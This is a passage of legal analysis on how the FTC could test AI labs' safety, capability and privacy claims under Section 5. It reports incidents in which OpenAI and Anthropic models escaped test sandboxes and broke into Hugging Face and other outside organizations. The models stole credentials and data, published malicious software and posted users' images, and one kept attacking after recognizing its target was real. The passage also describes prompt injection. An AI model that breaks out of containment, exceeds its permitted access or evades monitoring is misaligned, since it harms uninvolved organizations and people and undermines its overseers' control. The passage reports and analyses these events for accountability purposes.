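The FTC first held in *Pfizer* (1972) that making a product claim without a reasonable basis violates Section 5, though it dismissed the complaint against the company. Pfizer had advertised that Un-Burn, a sunburn treatment, anesthetized nerves in the skin. At the time, the FTC called unsupported claims unfair. By 1983 it was also treating them as deceptive, because most objective claims imply that the seller has grounds for them.

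How much proof a company needs depends on six considerations, known as the *Pfizer* factors:

- the type of product
- the type of claim
- the consequences if the claim is false
- the benefits if it is true
- the cost of developing proof
- the amount of proof that experts in the field consider reasonable

If an advertiser refers to particular evidence, for example by writing "tests show", it must have at least that evidence.

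Under these factors, a lab would need strong proof before telling customers that an agent could safely run unsupervised. An agent with access to a company's files can do serious damage, and customers can't easily check the claim. The lab could hardly argue that testing costs too much, because frontier labs already test their models extensively. But experts have not agreed on any test that would establish that a model will behave well in every situation, so absolute safety claims are almost impossible to substantiate. To substantiate a narrower claim, such as that a model refused 99% of the harmful requests in a named test, the lab only needs to have run the test properly and described it fairly.

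### How the FTC has applied the test to AI

The FTC has used these rules against several smaller AI companies. All five companies below settled, so no court ruled on the evidence.

| Company and year of the FTC's announcement | Claim | What the FTC alleged | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay, 2024 | Its "robot lawyer" could stand in for a human one | The company never tested whether its work matched a lawyer's | $193,000, notice to past subscribers |
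| Evolv, 2024 | Its AI scanners detected weapons and ignored harmless items | The scanners missed weapons, including a seven-inch knife that a student was then stabbed with at school | Some schools could cancel their contracts |
| IntelliVision, 2024 | Its facial recognition had "zero gender or racial bias" | Error rates varied with sex and ethnicity | No claims about accuracy or bias without reliable testing |
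| accessiBe, 2025 | Its AI tool could make any website meet accessibility standards | The tool often failed to do so | $1 million |
| Workado, 2025 | Its detector recognized AI-written text with 98% accuracy | Independent testing found 53% accuracy on general text | No claims about effectiveness without reliable evidence, notice to customers |

Workado's detector did little better than a coin toss because, according to the FTC, the company had built it to classify academic writing but sold it to people checking ordinary web content. Firestone similarly advertised that a tire stopped 25% quicker but had tested it on only one type of surface. Frontier labs face the same problem with benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks they use to compare models. A high score on short programming exercises would not by itself support a claim that an agent can maintain a bank's software.

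The Evolv case is the closest to a case about AI safety claims. The buyers were institutions, the claim concerned physical danger, and a false sense of security was part of the harm. The DoNotPay case was simpler because the FTC could point to the lack of testing without having to measure how bad the legal advice was.

The IntelliVision case may be the most awkward for the labs. Ferguson, then a commissioner, supported the settlement in a separate statement. He noted that "bias" can mean different things, and argued that a company that doesn't say which it means must be able to substantiate every reasonable meaning. "Aligned", which AI developers use for models that behave as intended, is at least as ambiguous. A customer might take it to mean that the model follows instructions, refuses harmful requests or won't deceive its user. On Ferguson's reasoning, a lab that advertised an "aligned"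 model without defining the term would need evidence for all of these.

Ferguson's FTC has kept bringing cases over deceptive marketing while pulling back elsewhere. It withdrew an order against Rytr, whose tool other people could have used to deceive (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). But it finalized the Workado order, and in August 2025 it sued Air AI over allegedly false claims about performance, earnings and refunds. Air AI sold software that it said could replace human sales staff. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) described the FTC's aim as limiting theories that could hold back AI innovation while still policing deceptive marketing.

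In July 2026 the FTC proposed applying Section 5's ban on deception more broadly. An executive order had directed it to explain how Section 5 applies when developers change a model's outputs to satisfy state laws, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026). Under the proposal, a company might be deceiving consumers if it steers outputs toward an objective it has not disclosed. Wanting to comply with state law would not be a defense, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026).

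The reasoning is that people use an AI system for their own goals, so they reasonably expect it to work toward those goals unless the company tells them otherwise. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* noted that this extends deception beyond claims about a product to the design of the model itself.

The proposal addressed political and legal pressure on outputs, but the same reasoning could apply to agents. If selling an AI system implies that it works toward the user's goal, a lab that knew its agent often cheated or ignored limits might have to warn buyers. This would go beyond the proposal, though, because an agent that misbehaves is not carrying out a secret objective of the company. A policy statement also does not bind the courts.

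### Facts, promises and forecasts in what labs publish

Labs make safety and capability claims in advertisements, system cards (accounts of a model's abilities, tests and safeguards) and safety frameworks (the precautions a lab will take as its models become more capable). The FTC would have to prove different things about a statement of fact, a promise and a forecast, so the type of document matters less than the type of claim.

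When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it said the model's answers were about 45% less likely to contain a factual error than those of GPT-4o, an earlier model. It said it had tested GPT-5 with web search on, using prompts representative of real ChatGPT traffic. This is an express factual claim about a central feature of the product, so the FTC would presume it material. The dispute would be over whether OpenAI had substantiated it. Investigators would check how often human reviewers agreed with the AI model OpenAI used to grade the answers, and whether the prompts were representative. OpenAI's description of its method helps its case, because readers could see what the number measured.

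OpenAI promised in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework to have safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm before deploying any model that reaches its "High" capability level. The FTC would first ask whether reasonable customers took this as a firm commitment, and then whether OpenAI kept it. The agency has long treated failure to deliver promised services as deceptive. But this promise concerned deployment, so a model's escape during testing would not clearly break it. OpenAI promised safeguards during both development and deployment only for models that reach the higher "Critical" level.

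OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and said it would publicly acknowledge the change. This disclosure weakens a claim that customers expected the requirements to stay fixed. But OpenAI would break its own condition if it relaxed them without a public acknowledgment.

In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on his blog that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change companies' output. A forecast isn't deceptive just because it turns out to be wrong. The FTC would need evidence that Altman didn't believe it, or that readers reasonably understood it as a statement about an existing product. Either would be difficult to prove because he wrote "might". The case would be stronger if a salesperson had used the same forecast to sell agents to a business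 when OpenAI's own tests showed they couldn't do the work.

Incident reports can contain factual claims too. *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said its standard safeguards, which it had reduced or removed for the tests, would have blocked the conduct in its 2026 incidents. This may be the most important claim in the disclosure for customers, because it implies that the version they use is safe from this failure. Anthropic would need a reasonable basis for the claim, such as results from repeating the tests with the safeguards on.

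In the tests that went wrong, Anthropic's prompt falsely stated that Claude was in a simulation without internet access. As Brinsa pointed out, this prompt is not advertising. Only a model received it, and no consumer bought anything because of it. But if a company told business customers in a sales presentation that agents ran in contained environments, that could be a product claim.

The prompt suggests that the people who designed the test believed the machines were offline, which counts against any accusation that they lied. But a sincere belief does not substantiate a claim, so if Anthropic had told customers that it isolated its test systems, the FTC would ask whether anyone had checked the connection first. Brinsa wrote that the earliest incidents dated from April and that Anthropic found them only in late July, so for about three months the company's own monitoring had not shown that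 the prompt was wrong.

### The White House accord of September 2026

The leaders of the largest AI companies made new promises on 29 September. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI signed an accord with President Trump. The companies agreed to adopt "robust internal controls", have an independent external auditor assess whether the controls work, and set up board committees to review the auditors' reports. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball, 2026) reports that the controls include monitoring models' capabilities and alignment and preventing the models from hacking other systems.

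Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it. Duball noted that Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with problems, but not the FTC. Zweifel-Keegan nevertheless argued that the FTC can enforce such commitments. A law firm's article, *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023), had made the same argument about AI companies' earlier promises to the Biden White House.

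The argument is sound as far as it goes. The FTC would be accusing a company of misleading the public about its plans, not enforcing the accord as a contract. A company can mislead people with a promise it had no duty to make. The agency has brought many cases over broken privacy promises, including false claims of participating in voluntary data protection programs.

The strength of a case would depend on which promise a company broke. The promise to hire an independent auditor is the easiest to test, because a company either hires one or doesn't. The promise of "robust" controls is much harder to test, since a lab could suffer a serious incident and still argue that its controls were robust by industry standards. The promise to prevent hacking falls somewhere in between. The FTC would have to show that consumers understood it as a guarantee that no model would break into anything, rather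 than a commitment to build controls against hacking.

Materiality could be a bigger obstacle. The FTC presumes that advertising claims matter to buyers because companies choose to pay for them. That reasoning applies poorly to a document that executives signed at the White House under political pressure. But the presumption would apply if a lab put the accord on its sales pages or told business customers that an independent auditor had approved its controls.

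The accord also can't support a case about the incidents that prompted it, because they happened before the companies signed. The FTC would have to base that case on claims the companies made earlier.

### Defenses the labs could raise

Security teams at large customers read system cards, and the FTC would judge claims aimed at such customers from their point of view. A lab might argue that hardly any consumers read the cards, which can run to hundreds of pages. This is probably true of the general public, but labs and their sales staff also repeat the most favorable results where more people see them.

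A lab that argues consumers don't read its system card would struggle to claim that the card's warnings correct an overconfident advertisement.

A stronger policy objection is that aggressive deception cases could lead labs to disclose less. A lab that publishes detailed test results gives the FTC statements to check, while one that publishes nothing mostly avoids the risk of a deception case. California law limits this effect by requiring large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks. The FTC could limit it further by focusing on advertisements that contradict a system card and not pursuing candid cards.

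Labs could also argue that their wording is aspirational. Safety frameworks are full of phrases such as "we aim to" and "we intend to", and courts have accepted similar defenses in investor lawsuits. In 2017 a federal appeals court ruled for Hewlett-Packard, whose chief executive had broken the company's ethics code, because the code described how people should behave and did not promise that everyone would. A lab could reasonably make the same argument about a sentence like "safety is central to everything we do".

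That defense weakens when the company's records show that it wasn't pursuing the aim. OpenAI staff raised concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face break-in, and the company ignored them, according to a New York Times report that Duball summarized. The newspaper had seen emails in which executives called for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. One overruled warning would not prove that OpenAI's stated commitment to safety was insincere, because companies often reject internal advice. A consistent pattern of overruled warnings might, and the FTC's demand for documents on safeguards would probably reveal the pattern if there was one.

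The constitutional defense is that safety research is not commercial speech. The First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech, but it strongly protects scientific and political debate, even when a speaker is wrong. The FTC (2016) limited its policy statement on disguised advertising to commercial speech, which it identifies using factors from a case against the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds.

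In 1985 Reynolds paid for what looked like an opinion piece on smoking and heart disease, arguing that a large government-funded study had weakened the case against cigarettes. An administrative judge dismissed the FTC's complaint because he considered the piece protected opinion. In 1988 the commissioners reinstated the complaint after weighing whether the company had paid to publish the message, whether the message discussed a product and its attributes, and whether the company had an economic motive. Reynolds later settled.

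Court decisions since then give each side something to use:

- In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's highest court held that Nike's public statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories were commercial speech, although many of them were press releases and letters. The US Supreme Court agreed to review the decision but then dismissed the case without ruling on it.
- In *ONY v. Cornerstone Therapeutics* (2013), a federal appeals court in New York refused to let one drug company sue another for false advertising over conclusions in a scientific article. Scientists legitimately disagreed about the subject, and the article had described its data accurately.
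- In *POM Wonderful v. FTC* (2015), the appeals court in Washington upheld most of the FTC's findings against a maker of pomegranate juice. POM had promoted the results of a small study on heart disease even though a larger one had found no overall benefit.

A general paper on how models learn to deceive that mentions no product for sale would almost certainly have full protection, as would Amodei's public warnings about the dangers of AI. System cards are harder to classify. They report research, often including results that embarrass the company, but they also describe a named product, and labs usually publish them the day it goes on sale. A court might well protect a card's scientific conclusions but let the FTC challenge an advertisement that quoted them selectively, as POM did with its studies.

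The FTC could use a system card as evidence even if the First Amendment fully protects the card. The Supreme Court held in *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993) that the amendment does not prevent the government from using speech as evidence. If a lab reported in a card that its agent sometimes evaded controls, and then advertised that the agent always stayed within them, the FTC could cite the card to prove what the company knew.

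## Testing whether personal data was misused

The United States has no general federal privacy statute. Congress has instead protected particular kinds of data: credit reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, customer records at financial institutions under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, and information that websites and apps collect from children under 13 under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA). None of these laws covers an ordinary adult's conversations with a chatbot. About twenty states have broader privacy laws, but state officials enforce them.

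The FTC therefore has to rely on Section 5 for most of what people type into ChatGPT or Claude. It can argue that a company broke a privacy promise, applied new terms to data it had already collected, or had data security weak enough to be unfair.

Very little is public about whether the FTC is pursuing any of these arguments in the 2026 investigation, so any account of a data case against the labs is a guess at what the agency could argue. Privacy is among the subjects of the October demands, according to Curi's source and Anthropic's filing, but no FTC official has identified a broken promise, a group of affected users or misused data. The Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers* mentioned the agency's past actions against companies that failed to protect consumers' data, but only as background on its powers.

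### Broken privacy promises

A privacy policy contains claims about a product, so the FTC can test it for deception as it would an advertisement. Few people read these policies, but the presumption that express claims are material still applies.

Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading program, promised not to sell, rent or loan customers' personal information without their explicit consent. It also promised never to give anyone information about children under 13. In April 2003 it began renting customers' names, addresses, phone numbers and purchase histories, along with their children's age ranges and gender, according to the FTC's *In the Matter of Gateway Learning Corp., Complaint* (2004). Marketers used the information for direct mail and sales calls. The FTC could compare the dated policy with the rental records to show that Gateway had broken both promises.

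The FTC later used the same approach against a company that trained AI. Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, had told users that it would delete their photos if they deactivated their accounts. In 2021 the FTC alleged that the company had kept the photos and had misled many users about when it applied facial recognition. Everalbum settled and had to delete the algorithms it had built with users' photos.

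Investigators would find it hard to check whether a lab had kept a promise not to train on someone's chats, because a finished model contains no list of its training text. They would need the policy in force on the day of each chat, the history of the user's training setting, and logs of the data used in each training run. If a chat appears in a training log even though the user had switched training off, the lab broke its promise. A promise to delete chats within 30 days would be easier to test, because investigators could check the lab's retention settings and deletion logs.

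A software bug could cause such a breach, and good faith would not excuse it. But the commissioners would probably see no public interest in suing over a few stray chats that the company found and removed.

Companies make privacy promises on product screens too. In the summer of 2025, search engines listed some ChatGPT conversations that users had shared by link. OpenAI had offered a checkbox that made a shared chat discoverable, and it withdrew the feature after the publicity. FedScoop (2025) published consumer complaints to the FTC, including one alleging that OpenAI hadn't adequately warned users about indexing and that they had to delete their links one by one. The allegation is unproven, and OpenAI could answer that users had ticked the box. The FTC would want to see the screen as it looked at the time.

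### New terms for data already collected

On 20 June 2003, after it had started renting out the data, Gateway posted a revised policy that allowed the practice. It did nothing to alert customers to the change, and it kept renting out information collected under the old promise until about 1 July. It earned roughly $4,608 in total.

The FTC described this as its first case over a material change to a privacy policy. It charged Gateway with unfairness for applying the new terms to old data, and with deception for failing to announce the change as promised. The law firm Loeb & Loeb (2024) drew the same distinction in its advice to clients. A company that never promised to announce changes can therefore still act unfairly by applying them to old data without consent.

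The FTC (2004) explained in its account of the settlement that unwanted direct mail was part of the injury to customers. A similar injury would be difficult to show in a case about AI training, because people usually don't notice when their chats enter a training set. The FTC would have to identify a different injury, such as a model repeating something private, or argue that losing control of sensitive information is itself an injury.

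The FTC's *In the Matter of Gateway Learning Corp., Decision and Order* (2004) barred Gateway from applying material policy changes to data it had already collected unless customers expressly opted in. Gateway also had to keep dated copies of its policies, proof of customers' consent, and invoices and records for any data it disclosed. An investigator would want much the same documents from an AI lab, but the order bound only Gateway and was due to expire in September 2024.

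In February 2024, FTC staff applied the principle to AI in a blog post whose title included the words "Quietly Changing Your Terms of Service Could Be Unfair or Deceptive" (Crowell & Moring, *Again, AI Does Not Change The Law*, 2024). Staff wrote that AI companies want ever more data and can most easily get it from their own users, to whom they have already made privacy commitments. They warned that a company might break the law if it began training AI on people's data and told them only through "a surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms.

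Besides Gateway, the post cited a 2023 case against a genetic testing company that had changed its terms to let it share customers' data with more kinds of businesses. Both companies settled, so neither case produced a court ruling on retroactive changes. The staff post is not a rule, and it concerned changes that are both quiet and retroactive. A lab that announces new terms clearly and applies them only to future chats is in a much better position.

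### Training on users' chats

Before Anthropic changed its terms in August 2025, it trained on consumer chats only if users explicitly enabled the setting, according to *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025). Wheeler was writing for Open Terms Archive, which keeps dated copies of companies' terms. *Anthropic users face a new choice*, by the TechCrunch journalist Loizos (2025), says more simply that Anthropic had not used consumer chats for training. In a deception case, the FTC would have to prove exactly what Anthropic had promised, so the archived wording would be better evidence than a news summary.

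Under the new terms, Anthropic may train on a consumer's chats unless the person opts out. OpenAI had already been doing this with ChatGPT. Their main consumer terms in late 2025, after Anthropic's change, were quite similar:

| | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Training on consumer chats | Yes, unless the user opts out | Yes, unless the user opts out |
| Chats covered by a change of setting | New chats | New or resumed chats |
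| Retention | Until the user deletes the chat, then normally up to 30 days | Up to five years if the user allows training, otherwise 30 days |
| Exceptions after opting out | Chats the user submits as feedback | Feedback, and chats flagged for safety review |
| Business customers' data | Not used for training by default | Not used for training by default |

Either company can revise its terms at any time, so the FTC would have to match each chat to the version then in force. Deadlines can change too. Early reports said existing Claude users had to choose by 28 September 2025, but the notice from Anthropic (2025) gave 8 October.

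Anthropic avoided Gateway's main mistakes. It showed existing users a notice in the app, required them to make a choice to keep using Claude, and left old chats out of training unless users resumed them. The rule on resumed chats is the part of the change most open to challenge. A user who returned to a long conversation from early 2025 could bring text written under the old terms into training. Anthropic disclosed this, but the FTC could ask whether users understood it when they clicked.

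The FTC could also examine the notice's design. ICAI's *Anthropic's Claude to Begin AI Training on User Chats by Default* (2025) reports that the notice had a prominent "Accept" button and a smaller training switch already set to "On". Users could change their minds later, but they could not withdraw data Anthropic had already used. In its Amazon Prime case, the FTC accused Amazon of using confusing screens to sign people up without their real consent. It could make a similar argument here, using each version of the notice, a log of users' choices and any tests of how the design affected them. But Anthropic could reply that the switch was visible and that people had weeks to decide. On the public facts, a case over this change looks fairly weak.

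A case against OpenAI would more likely depend on whether it honored users' settings and its own deletion periods. Exceptions to those periods can matter a lot. In May 2025, a judge in the New York Times's copyright lawsuit ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI had told users that it might keep data longer to meet legal obligations, so obeying the order did not break its promise.

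OpenAI made another testable promise in January 2026, when it announced that it would try out ads in ChatGPT but would not sell users' data to advertisers. Gateway broke a very similar promise. The FTC could check OpenAI's promise against advertising contracts and records of data transfers, though nothing public suggests that OpenAI has broken it.

### Children's data

COPPA requires a company to get a parent's verifiable consent before it collects personal information from a child under 13. It applies to services aimed at children, and to general services whose operators actually know a user is under 13. The FTC enforces it through a separate rule, 16 C.F.R. Part 312, and can seek civil penalties for a first violation. The law covers information collected from children themselves. Gateway had collected information about children from their parents, so the FTC used Section 5.

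Anthropic requires Claude's users to be at least 18, and OpenAI requires ChatGPT's users to be at least 13. A lab could still have actual knowledge of a younger user if, for instance, staff reviewed a conversation in which a child gave her age. Age checks, flagged conversations and support messages from parents would help show what the lab knew.

Wanting to improve an AI product does not excuse a violation. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle charges that it had kept children's recordings from its Alexa assistant indefinitely and undermined parents' requests to delete them. Amazon had used the recordings to improve Alexa's understanding of children's speech. When the FTC revised its children's privacy rule in 2025, it banned indefinite retention of children's data and took the position that companies need separate parental consent before disclosing such data to others for AI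 training.

One aim of the FTC's 2025 study of companion chatbots was to learn whether companies were following the COPPA Rule, according to PYMNTS. No public report mentions questions about COPPA in the 2026 demands. COPPA does not protect teenagers aged 13 to 17, so the FTC would have to use Section 5 for them as it does for adults.

### Security weak enough to be unfair

A company can violate Section 5 by failing to protect personal data adequately, even if it never promised to do so. The leading decision is the Third Circuit's *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015). Hackers broke into the hotel company's systems three times in 2008 and 2009 and stole the payment card information of more than 619,000 people, which led to at least $10.6 million in fraud.

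The FTC alleged that Wyndham let hotels store card details in readable text and failed to put firewalls at critical points. At one hotel, the username and password for remote access were both "micros". The company failed to check its network for the malicious software used in the first attack, and hackers used it again. Wyndham learned of the second attack about two months later, after customers complained of fraudulent charges.

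The judges in the Wyndham case held that a company can be liable for harm it should have foreseen, even when someone else's crime is the more direct cause. They therefore rejected Wyndham's argument that a business does not treat its customers unfairly when criminals attack the business itself. They also rejected the argument that Congress would not have passed COPPA and other specific data laws if the FTC already had power over data security. Those laws had other purposes, such as requiring the FTC to write rules or making violations easier to prove.

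Wyndham claimed in its privacy policy to follow "industry standard practices", so customers had no reason to avoid the danger by booking another hotel. The court found it plausible that this helped to satisfy the requirement that consumers could not reasonably avoid the injury. By the same reasoning, a lab's exaggerated security claim could support an unfairness charge as well as a deception charge.

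To prove a case like this against a lab, the FTC would need access logs showing who or what reached the data, earlier warnings and audits, and evidence of what better protection would have cost. The FTC never had to prove its case against Wyndham, because the court assumed the allegations were true when deciding whether to dismiss the lawsuit, and Wyndham settled in December 2015.

### Whether companies had fair notice

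Wyndham's other main argument relied on the Due Process Clause, which requires the government to give people fair notice of what the law forbids. The FTC had never issued a general rule on the security measures companies needed, and Wyndham said it was entitled to know the FTC's requirements with "ascertainable certainty".

The Third Circuit replied that this demanding standard applies when judges defer to an agency's interpretation of the law. Wyndham had insisted that no FTC interpretation deserved deference, so the court had to interpret Section 5 itself. Wyndham therefore needed notice only of what the statute meant, and it had that notice if it could reasonably foresee that a court might find its conduct unfair.

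The judges thought Wyndham could foresee this. The statute calls for comparing costs and benefits, which here meant weighing the likelihood and size of the harm to customers against the cost of stronger security. After the second attack, they wrote, the risk of liability should have been "painfully clear". The FTC had also published a security guide in 2007 and filed complaints against companies with similar failings. But the court agreed with Wyndham that consent orders were of little use for working out what the law specifically requires. This also limits how far the FTC could rely on its settlement with Gateway.

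An AI lab could argue that the FTC has never published a comparable guide to containing AI agents. That argument would be weak if the failure was ordinary, such as a test machine left connected to the internet. It would be stronger if a model did something that experts had not expected and that no affordable safeguard would have stopped. The Supreme Court probably made the argument harder in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), which ended judges' deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. Courts now have to interpret Section 5 themselves, as the Third Circuit did.

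*Wyndham* binds federal trial courts only in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, where judges could find the decision persuasive but would not have to follow it.

### Scraped data about people who never signed up

Labs also train models on text they scrape from the web, which includes personal information about people who have never used a chatbot or received a privacy promise from the lab. A broken-promise case would be possible only if the lab had made a false public claim, for example that it removed phone numbers and home addresses before training. Training-data logs and tests of the lab's filters would show whether the claim was true.

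If a lab made no false claim, the FTC would have to prove unfairness, and the agency's past statements would make that harder. In 1998 and 2000 it acknowledged that it could not require companies to adopt broad privacy practices. Its lawyer explained during the *Wyndham* case that companies had been "just collecting" information at the time, and that consumers had not been injured. A lab could make the same argument about copying public web pages.

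The FTC would have a better case if a model revealed the information. In July 2023 Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, told Congress about reports of people's sensitive information "showing up in response to an inquiry from somebody else", according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2023), a blog on AI litigation. Fortune (2023) reported that the FTC's demand to OpenAI that month also covered scraping public data. Besides the logs, investigators would want the company's responses to people who asked it to remove their details, and the results of tests for whether the model repeats its training data.

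The FTC has had some success in arguing that a loss of privacy is an injury in itself. It sued Kochava, a data broker that sold location data from the phones of people who, for the most part, had never dealt with the company. In 2024 a federal judge in Idaho let the case proceed on the theory that the invasion of privacy could be a substantial injury. But records of someone's visits to a clinic or a church are much more private than a page anyone can open, so the ruling would help the FTC only with the most sensitive scraped data.

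Ferguson took a fairly narrow view in December 2024, before he became chairman. He supported charges that two other brokers had sold precise location data without people's consent, but dissented from a charge that one of them had acted unfairly by keeping data indefinitely. He would probably be more willing to sue over a harmful disclosure than over scraping alone.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, asked the FTC in *In re OpenAI* (2024) to investigate OpenAI and seek the deletion of improperly obtained data and AI models. The FTC does not have to act on such a request and has not announced any action in response.

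### Data that AI agents reach

When someone connects an agent to an email account, the agent may read messages from hundreds of other people. The user has allowed the company to use this information for a task, but not necessarily to keep it or train on it. Whether the company may do either depends largely on what it told the user. When OpenAI launched Operator, a web-browsing agent, in January 2025, it said it might keep deleted chats and screenshots for up to 90 days, compared with 30 for ordinary ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI had published the longer period, though it might have surprised users who knew only the shorter one. The FTC would have a stronger case if access and training logs showed that a lab had kept screenshots past its own deadline or trained on them against a user's choice.

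Agents also create a security problem like the one in *Wyndham*. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or email, and an agent that follows them may send the user's private data to the attacker. Developers have warned about this attack, called prompt injection, for years, so a lab could hardly claim that it was unforeseeable. But nobody has found a complete defense, so the dispute would be over whether the lab used the protections available at a reasonable cost, such as asking the user before the agent sends data to a new address.

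The data theory is harder to apply when an agent enters a system without permission. In one of the incidents Anthropic disclosed, a model viewed one person's data in another organization's system. Anthropic had presumably made that person no promise, and it was not storing the data for anyone. Wyndham had failed to keep intruders out of its own network. The court's reasoning about foreseeable harm could also cover Anthropic's failure to keep its model out of another organization's system, but the FTC would be extending the decision. The FTC would also struggle to show substantial injury from one viewing of one person's data.

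The lab's handling of the data could matter more than the model's initial access to it. Session logs may contain a copy of whatever the model opened, and a lab might study those logs or use them to train later models. Investigators could check the lab's records to find out who had access to the copy, whether and when the lab deleted it, and whether any of it was added to a training set. If the lab had told the affected organization that it had deleted the data, investigators could use the same records to check whether that was true.

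If an AI agent breaks into an organization that protected its customers' data poorly, that organization can face its own Section 5 case. Under *Wyndham*, it could not escape liability just because someone else's model carried out the attack.

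## Testing whether harm by an AI agent is unfair

An AI agent can break into a stranger's computers even if the lab that built it made no false claims and kept its privacy promises. To bring a case over the break-in itself, the FTC would have to show that the lab acted unfairly. Reuters called the investigation the first official US regulatory action on rogue AI agents.

### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

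In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. It had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in public products and relied on a sandbox to contain the models. The models escaped, and from about 10 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test's answers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also copied some private test material into a public dataset.

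Hugging Face detected the intruder itself and announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI received its own security alert on 19 July, connected it with Hugging Face the next day, and disclosed its involvement on 21 July. In updates a week later, OpenAI (2026) said the models had also entered four accounts on four other services, but that it had seen no wider harm to those services.

OpenAI had earlier signs of trouble. Agents first reached the internet without permission on 26 May, and an internal team noticed unauthorized activity late that month. On 4 July agents overloaded an internal system and caused an outage. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed testing, but says the leaders who handled the outage did not know how far the agents' activity went. Representative Greg Casar wrote in a letter to OpenAI that its security systems had also flagged suspicious activity on 27 June,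 and he asked about reports that someone had disconnected monitoring systems during earlier tests.

### Anthropic's models and three outside organizations

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. In Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reports that it reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had entered real organizations' systems. All six took place within or through a test environment run by Irregular, an outside evaluator. Three organizations were the victims:

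- One model attacked a company whose web address matched the name of the test's fictional target. It took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data, which Anthropic considers the most serious damage. The model carried on after recognizing that the company was real.
- Another model published malicious software in a public code library. The software stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's infrastructure.
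- A third model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application. It stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

The earliest incidents date from April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, identified all three cases the next day and published its account on 30 July. By then it had made contact with two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. In its October filing to investors, Anthropic counted four models that had reached real systems, one more than it had counted in July.

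### Reviews that found more incidents

Outside researchers exposed another OpenAI case before the company did. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents left about 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI acknowledged on 5 September that it had not made the episode public. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that some employees had known about it for weeks. A Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026), says that agents also used more than 10 other websites for unauthorized messages but did not hack them.

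More disclosures followed quickly. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported on 16 September that the company was also introducing an internal process for reporting safety problems. On 25 September OpenAI said its agents had posted more than 50 images from ChatGPT users online (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*). Brinsa put the number at 53 and said the images came from users who had not opted out of model training. OpenAI would not say whether the images were AI-generated or identified real people (The Jerusalem Post, *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*).

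*OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that OpenAI had by then notified dozens of third parties, starting with those whose security its models may have bypassed or whose services they may have disrupted. OpenAI has also described a model that entered a real website during one of Irregular's tests, though Irregular found no effect beyond that site's own data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* ranks the Hugging Face break-in as the most severe the company has found.

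On 26 September Mills reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were reviewing tens of thousands of incidents. Her sources said most were not known to have caused real-world harm, and some came from tests designed to provoke misbehavior. The total would probably be much smaller if the FTC counted only cases with an identifiable victim. A failed attempt to leave a sandbox injures nobody, although thousands of such attempts could help show that a lab should have expected one to succeed.

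### The unfairness test

In the 1970s the FTC used its power over unfair practices to enforce its own views of public policy. In a 2003 paper, the FTC itself called this a misuse that had alarmed Congress. The agency narrowed its approach in its 1980 Policy Statement on Unfairness, and in 1994 Congress put the core of that statement into law as 15 U.S.C. § 45(n). To show that a practice is unfair, the FTC must now prove that it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that no benefits outweigh it.

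The FTC may treat an established public policy as evidence, but can no longer make it the primary basis for its decision. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which outlaws unauthorized access to computers, could therefore help the FTC argue that break-ins are harmful, but the agency would still have to prove that this break-in injured consumers. Policy can also help a company, because the FTC said in the 1980 statement that it would reconsider if a statute or other established policy affirmatively allowed a practice. A lab could point to government support for testing dangerous abilities before release, though that support doesn't permit careless testing.

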